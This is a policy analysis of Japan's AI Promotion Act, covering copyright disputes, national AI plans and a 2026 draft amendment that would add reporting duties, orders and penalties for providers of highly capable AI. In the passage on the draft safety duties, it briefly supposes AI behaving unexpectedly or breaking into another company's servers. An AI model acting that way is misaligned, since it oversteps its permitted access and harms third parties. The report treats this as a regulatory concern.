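Critics can fairly ask why a public that mostly wanted AI regulated received a law without penalties, even if the government expected the law to reassure people. In surveys summarized by KeAi, Japanese respondents score among the highest on objective tests of AI knowledge but have the least confidence in their own understanding. The researchers attribute the public's reluctance toward AI mainly to a lack of trust. If people underestimate what they know, experience and education may help more than penalties. But trust also depends on what happens when something goes wrong, and the surveys do not test whether people would trust AI more under binding rules.

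The government's consultation process added to the distrust. In November 2025 it allowed less than a week for comments on outlines of the first AI Basic Plan and a guideline on proper conduct. In comments dated 27 November, the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association said it had to doubt whether the government meant to respect public opinion. It also found the policy outline tilted towards promotion, and asked for a proper account of AI's risks. Two weeks later, in comments on the draft guideline, it asked the government to delete a phrase that limited companies' disclosure to what was "technically possible". It argued that AI is often a black box and that companies could use this as an excuse not to disclose information.

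### A duty that experts read differently

Lawyers and policy analysts disagree on how strong the duty to cooperate is. White & Case overstated it, while FPF (working from a machine translation) and CSIS understate it by describing it as a duty only to endeavour to cooperate. Even a company that reads the duty correctly cannot tell from the Act which future measures it will have to support or how much information officials may request.

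The argument that this uncertainty does companies little harm is convincing while the Act has no penalties. CSIS expects officials to avoid heavy demands and to respect trade secrets when they advise companies, and a company that misjudges the duty faces no fine. If the Diet attached fines to the same wording, companies could make the complaint that Keidanren made about the EU draft.

The EU Act also leaves companies with some uncertainty. Its duties are much more detailed, but companies need technical standards to know how to meet them, and those standards were late.

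### Creators, newspapers and Article 30-4

The most persistent opposition concerns copyright. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the Diet added in 2018, allows anyone to use a work without permission if the purpose is not for people to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. This exception covers data analysis, including most AI training. It does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner" (quoted in Asia News Network's *Japan newspaper group calls on AI companies to get permission*, 2025). The exception covers only the training, so a company or user who publishes a close copy of a protected work can still infringe copyright.

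In their *生成ＡＩに関する共同声明* (2023), four associations of newspapers, magazines, book publishers and photographers criticised the exception as extremely favourable to AI training by international standards. They also complained that its limit was unclear, that it did not forbid training on pirated copies, and that copyright owners had no effective remedy.

That November, in *ＡＩ時代における知的財産権に関する意見* (2023), the newspaper association asked for the law to be changed so that copyright owners could refuse AI training or companies would have to obtain permission. It also challenged the usual reading of Article 30-4. It argued that generative AI exists to satisfy people's intellectual and emotional wants, so companies can hardly claim that they train it for a purpose other than enjoyment. This argument treats the enjoyment of a new AI-generated text as if it were enjoyment of the works used in training.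 It is stronger when a company trains a model to reproduce the expression of particular works than when the model only learns general patterns of language.

The AI Promotion Act left Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act unchanged. On 4 June 2025, the day the government promulgated the AI Promotion Act, the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association issued its *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI*. It repeated its demand for consent and urged AI companies to respect robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell automated programs to stay away. By November the association was calling for new legislation. It argued that AI search answers keep readers from visiting news sites and so deprive the sites of the income that pays for reporting. In April 2026 it again asked for rules, this time specifically on AI search, according to Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Urges Rules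 on AI Search Services*.

The EU gives copyright owners more control than Japan does. EU copyright law lets them opt out of most commercial data mining, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. In their April 2026 submission, the Japanese publishers cite the European opt-out but ask for prior permission to be the norm for commercial training.

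The government has so far responded with more soft law. In a draft code, it asked generative AI companies to disclose information about their training data and how they protect intellectual property. Japan's commercial broadcasters supported the code in a statement to the same panel, but insisted that companies must get permission to train on works if the resulting AI may offer people those works' expression to enjoy. Disclosure would help owners discover what companies have used, but would not give them payment or a right to refuse.

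CSIS defends the exception by arguing that it has contributed significantly to AI development in Japan, but gives no figures. The legal scholar Satoshi Narihara looks for a compromise in *生成AIとメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題*. He notes that news organisations can use AI in their reporting and supply it with good data, but the law does not yet specify how they should share in the profits. AI companies also have an interest in resolving this, since they will need new reporting to train on.

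### Whether light rules attract AI activity

Japan's own history is the strongest evidence against a simple link between light rules and investment. Japan had relied on soft law for AI since 2019, when its generous copyright exception also took effect, yet in 2023 it ranked only twelfth in private AI investment. Comparisons with other countries also give the claim little support. China, which steers AI through central directives, attracted far more investment than Japan, and German companies reported using generative AI more often than Japanese ones even after the EU had adopted its Act. The United States has light federal regulation and by far the most investment, but it also has the largest AI companies and much more capital.

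However, KeAi Publishing reports that personal use of generative AI in Japan has risen sharply since the Diet passed the Act, and that companies now try it out at close to international rates. The Act and the publicity around it may have helped. But AI products improved everywhere in the same period, and use was already rising in Japan before the Act.

FPF doubts that regulation alone decides where companies invest, and lists data, computing power, skilled people and the ease of doing business as other important factors. It leaves open whether companies will move to places with lighter rules or whether customers will come to prefer products that meet the EU's rules. Light rules at home are of limited benefit to Japanese exporters, because a company that sells recruitment software in Europe must meet the European rules when they apply.

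The gap between large and small companies has not narrowed in Japan since the Act. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University, Yokoyama's co-author, explains that promotion makes AI cheaper to try, but companies also need capital, technical staff and managers with enough authority to replace old systems and reorganise work around AI. Small companies often have none of these, whether the rules are strict or light.

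## The headquarters at work and the plan to add penalties (September 2025 to December 2026)

When the Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025, the AI Strategy Headquarters first worked on the two documents the Act requires, a guideline on proper conduct and a national plan. A panel of outside experts advised the headquarters, as both Diet committees had wanted, and by 20 November the Cabinet Office was reporting on the panel's discussions.

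### The guideline and the first plan

The headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025, according to One Asia Lawyers Group. It covers overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan as well as domestic ones. The law firm Clifford Chance notes in *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) that the headquarters did not define "appropriateness" or set any compulsory standard. Each company chooses measures that suit its AI, the intended use and its own role. White & Case adds that the guideline calls for an agile response to risk and makes separate recommendations to the government, businesses and the public. Because the guideline is flexible, a company can adapt it to almost any product, but an official who wants to advise a company under Article 16 has no fixed standard to hold it to.

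The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December. The plan has four policies: faster use of AI, stronger development at home, leadership in AI governance, and continued changes in society to suit AI. The government's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 was 502.7 billion yen (about $3.2 billion), equal to about 1% of private investment in American AI. White & Case count 455.9 billion yen of the budget as funding to build up Japan's ability to develop AI. The largest item, more than 387 billion yen, was for a multimodal foundation model, which works with images and other data as well as text.

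### The second plan

The second plan followed less than seven months later. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had succeeded Ishiba in October 2025, announced the draft at a meeting of the headquarters on 10 July 2026, and the cabinet adopted it on 14 July. Its slogan is "Japan AX". AX is short for "AI transformation", which means redesigning work and services on the assumption that AI will do part of them.

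In remarks published by the prime minister's office, Takaichi promised joint public and private investment in "vertical AI", systems built for a particular industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The investment would focus on industries where AI could make Japan more competitive, work with staff shortages, and strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity. Takaichi told ministers to build a domestic platform for developing physical AI, support the mass production of AI robots, and set up an international centre for AI robotics. She also wanted Japan to host an AI summit soon. To address risks, she promised to review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen AISI, so that the government could evaluate highly capable AI itself.

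Officials justified this programme mainly by the shortage of workers. In slides from the same month, the Cabinet Office wrote that the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about a fifth, or 15 million people, in thirty years. It cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could, if employers adopted them, reduce working hours by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

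So far, the industries with the worst shortages have adopted generative AI least. The online newspaper 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) published the figures in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), its article on the expert panel's October meeting. They come from a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers and show the share whose workplace had introduced generative AI, was testing it, or let staff use it if they wished.

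| Industry | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Health and social care | 8.9% |

The survey predates both plans, so it can only serve as a baseline for judging them. Newer data are consistent with the survey. In February 2026, Japanese people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude more than the world average for computing and office work, but less for transport, food service and other hands-on jobs. Officials cautioned that figures for one product do not measure AI adoption in general.

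The government has also not settled how to measure the plan's success. A working group that includes Yutaka Matsuo is reconsidering the indicators and should finish by March 2027. It is discussing whether to count public and private investment, and how to capture changes in the way organisations work, since the share of organisations that have introduced AI is a poor measure of those changes. Officials expect a third plan around June 2027.

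### Article 16 and the start of the review

The second plan promised a "proactive and constant" review of the Act and related rules. Two months earlier, the ruling LDP had called for a shift from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust" in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published on 19 May. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, made a similar point on 28 October, when he opened the first meeting of a working group on the legal framework. He said that a simple choice between tightening and loosening the rules was no longer enough.

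Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo chaired the seven-member group. Its members included a Keidanren representative, as well as Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, who had helped write the private draft of a binding law in February 2024. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the group's first two meetings, using the Cabinet Office's papers and minutes.

Members judged that Article 16, which lets the state gather information and give advice, worked in some cases and not in others. One thought it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another pointed out that the article deals with cases where someone's rights have already been violated, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Members also noted that industry-specific laws mostly govern the use of AI, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

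According to the group's draft outline of 18 November, officials had carried out inquiries under the article and some companies had not cooperated. The group did not name the companies or the inquiries, according to 日本時事新聞. In 2025 the government's advisers had expected a statute to influence firms even without penalties, and Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate. The refusals show that the advisers' expectation did not always hold, but it is unclear how often it failed because the group did not say how many companies answered.

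The refusals also explain much of the plan to add penalties. The government wanted to be able to act against ill-intentioned companies that refuse to talk to it, according to an 11 November Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese technology site ITHome.

### Which AI the new duties would cover

On 11 November officials presented a first draft of the new duties, and the group heard from six companies. A week later the group circulated its draft outline, and on 27 November, thirty days after the review's first meeting, the government's AI strategy panel produced the outline of a bill. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet.

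Officials narrowed the scope by separating AI systems above a certain level of capability from the rest, and a specific group of risks from all others. They saw a strong need for binding rules only where a highly capable system poses one of those specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else, including biased recruitment software and copyright.

The specific risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that could seriously disrupt society. Under the draft outline, a provider would have duties if its AI could play a central role in causing such harm and if people in Japan used the service to some extent. The group considered exempting services that carry little risk because of their design, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

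Foreign services that meet these conditions would be covered "as a matter of course". Jiji believes the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A Japanese company that builds another provider's model into its own product would probably not have the full duties, because the group thought it more reasonable for the original provider to make the model safe. This would protect the kind of business the government has wanted to make easy since 2025.

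The group has not decided which models count as "highly capable". EU and American state laws use the amount of computation in training, but a member argued that this amount will fall over time and that Japan should also measure what models can do. The government's advisers had made much the same objection to compute thresholds in early 2025. Capability tests would track the danger more closely, but they would require an evaluator that companies trust and that can keep up with new models. Companies would also find it harder to know in advance whether the law applies to them, and members warned that this uncertainty could make them overcautious. Officials may also be unable to identify the developer of a model with published weights.

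### From a recommendation to a penalty

| | Act in force since 2025 | Outlines of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Voluntary guidelines | Legal duty to take measures against the specific risks |
| Information | Companies must cooperate, but face no penalty for refusing | Companies must report serious harm and answer official demands for reports |
| Official response | Guidance and advice | Recommendation, then an order |
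| Penalties | None | For breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order |

Kyodo, again relayed by ITHome, gives examples of the safety duty. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers. People who only use AI would face no penalties under the amendment.

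If a chatbot started giving people usable instructions for attacking a power company's network, the government could demand a report from the provider and recommend stronger safeguards. If the provider ignored the recommendation, the government could order it to act, and could penalize it for disobeying the order. A provider that reported honestly and followed the recommendation would face no penalty under the amended Act, even if its earlier carelessness had made the attack possible. The draft outline is less clear on this sequence than Kyodo's account. In one passage the group described penalties for ignoring a recommendation, but its list of provisions mentioned only the reporting duty and orders.

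The group called these penalties "indirect". It thought regulating the development or use of AI as such was wrong, and wanted penalties mainly to make sure the government gets information quickly when serious harm has happened or seems likely. There is also a practical argument for this design. Nobody can list in advance every precaution that a future model will need, so a law that punished inadequate safety directly would be either vague or soon out of date, whereas an order can specify exactly what one company must do.

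Issuing a recommendation before an order causes delay. This process may work well for a weak safeguard that officials discover in time, but badly for an attack already under way. At the first meeting, members had raised the possibility of emergency orders, and of direct penalties where public safety is at stake. The draft outline rejected direct penalties, and its list of legal provisions does not include emergency orders.

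AISI would have a larger role, though the draft outline does not define it. The institute already evaluates the safety of models. In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, Hamza Faisal (2026) of the technology site Paktechstan reports that it would also assess whether a provider's safeguards are adequate. He adds that officials could inspect a company's premises and publish the names of companies that disregard recommendations or orders. He puts the maximum penalties at 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a business and a year in prison for an individual. These figures are uncertain because neither the draft outline of 18 November nor Jiji's report on the final outline gave any amounts.

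If Faisal's figure is right, the fine would be small for the companies the government has in mind. It would be lower than the $1 million maximum in American state laws such as California's, and far below the EU's fines. Compliance would then depend mostly on publicity, inspections and the risk of prosecution, which are weaker threats against a company with no staff or offices in Japan. Members had asked how Japan would enforce the rules abroad, since otherwise the burden would fall mostly on domestic companies. The draft outline extends the law to foreign providers without solving that problem.

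### What the companies asked for

The six companies at the November hearing were Japan's NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, plus Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld OpenAI's and Sakana AI's papers.

Anthropic supported binding rules, telling the group that voluntary efforts were not enough. It favoured clear duties for developers of the most advanced models, under government supervision, including reporting serious incidents and publishing or submitting a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's model evaluations and reports, and Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty. Anthropic already has staff and procedures for such work, so these rules would probably cost it less than a smaller rival, though limiting the duties to developers of the most advanced models would reduce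 that advantage.

Google was more cautious, advising against rigid rules and against any requirement that companies must meet before releasing a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover mainly cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, whatever its size or nationality and whether or not it publishes its model's weights.

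SB Intuitions, a SoftBank group company, also worried about unequal treatment. It argued that rules that did not reach foreign companies and servers would put the domestic companies that obeyed them at a disadvantage. It also asked officials to demand only the information they needed and to protect trade secrets.

The draft outline accommodates much of this. The group wanted Japan's rules to match those abroad, avoid duplicate paperwork and protect confidential technology. But none of the three got everything it asked for. The list of duties does not include regular risk reports of the kind Anthropic proposed, and officials could seek information when serious harm is likely but has not yet happened, which goes further than Google wanted.

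### Looser rules elsewhere

The working group saw no need to change the national policy of promoting AI and making Japan more competitive, and the government has continued to remove legal obstacles to using AI. On 10 July 2026, the day Takaichi announced the draft of the second plan, the upper house gave final approval to a law that makes it easier to use personal data to develop AI. Jiji Press reports in *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) that the law also strengthens safeguards against misuse. Two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, voted for it with the ruling coalition. The law should take effect within two years of promulgation, and the detailed rules are still to come.

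The government intends to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to remove obstacles to AI, according to *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026). That is about twice as many as in the earlier drive against rules that hindered AI.

Some of the hardest cases concern work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. On 24 November a separate government panel began discussing how much of this work AI may do, and it planned to settle its basic approach by the end of the year, 日本時事新聞 reports. Its conclusions could affect everyday use more than the penalties, which concern only a few providers. In health care, for example, where few workplaces use generative AI, hospitals need to know which tasks they may give it.

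The same panel is considering who is responsible for contracts made by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. If an agent places an order that exceeds its user's budget, the loss might fall on the user, the seller or the company that provides the agent. Making AI easier to use may require a new rule here, because a business can't price that risk until it knows who bears it.
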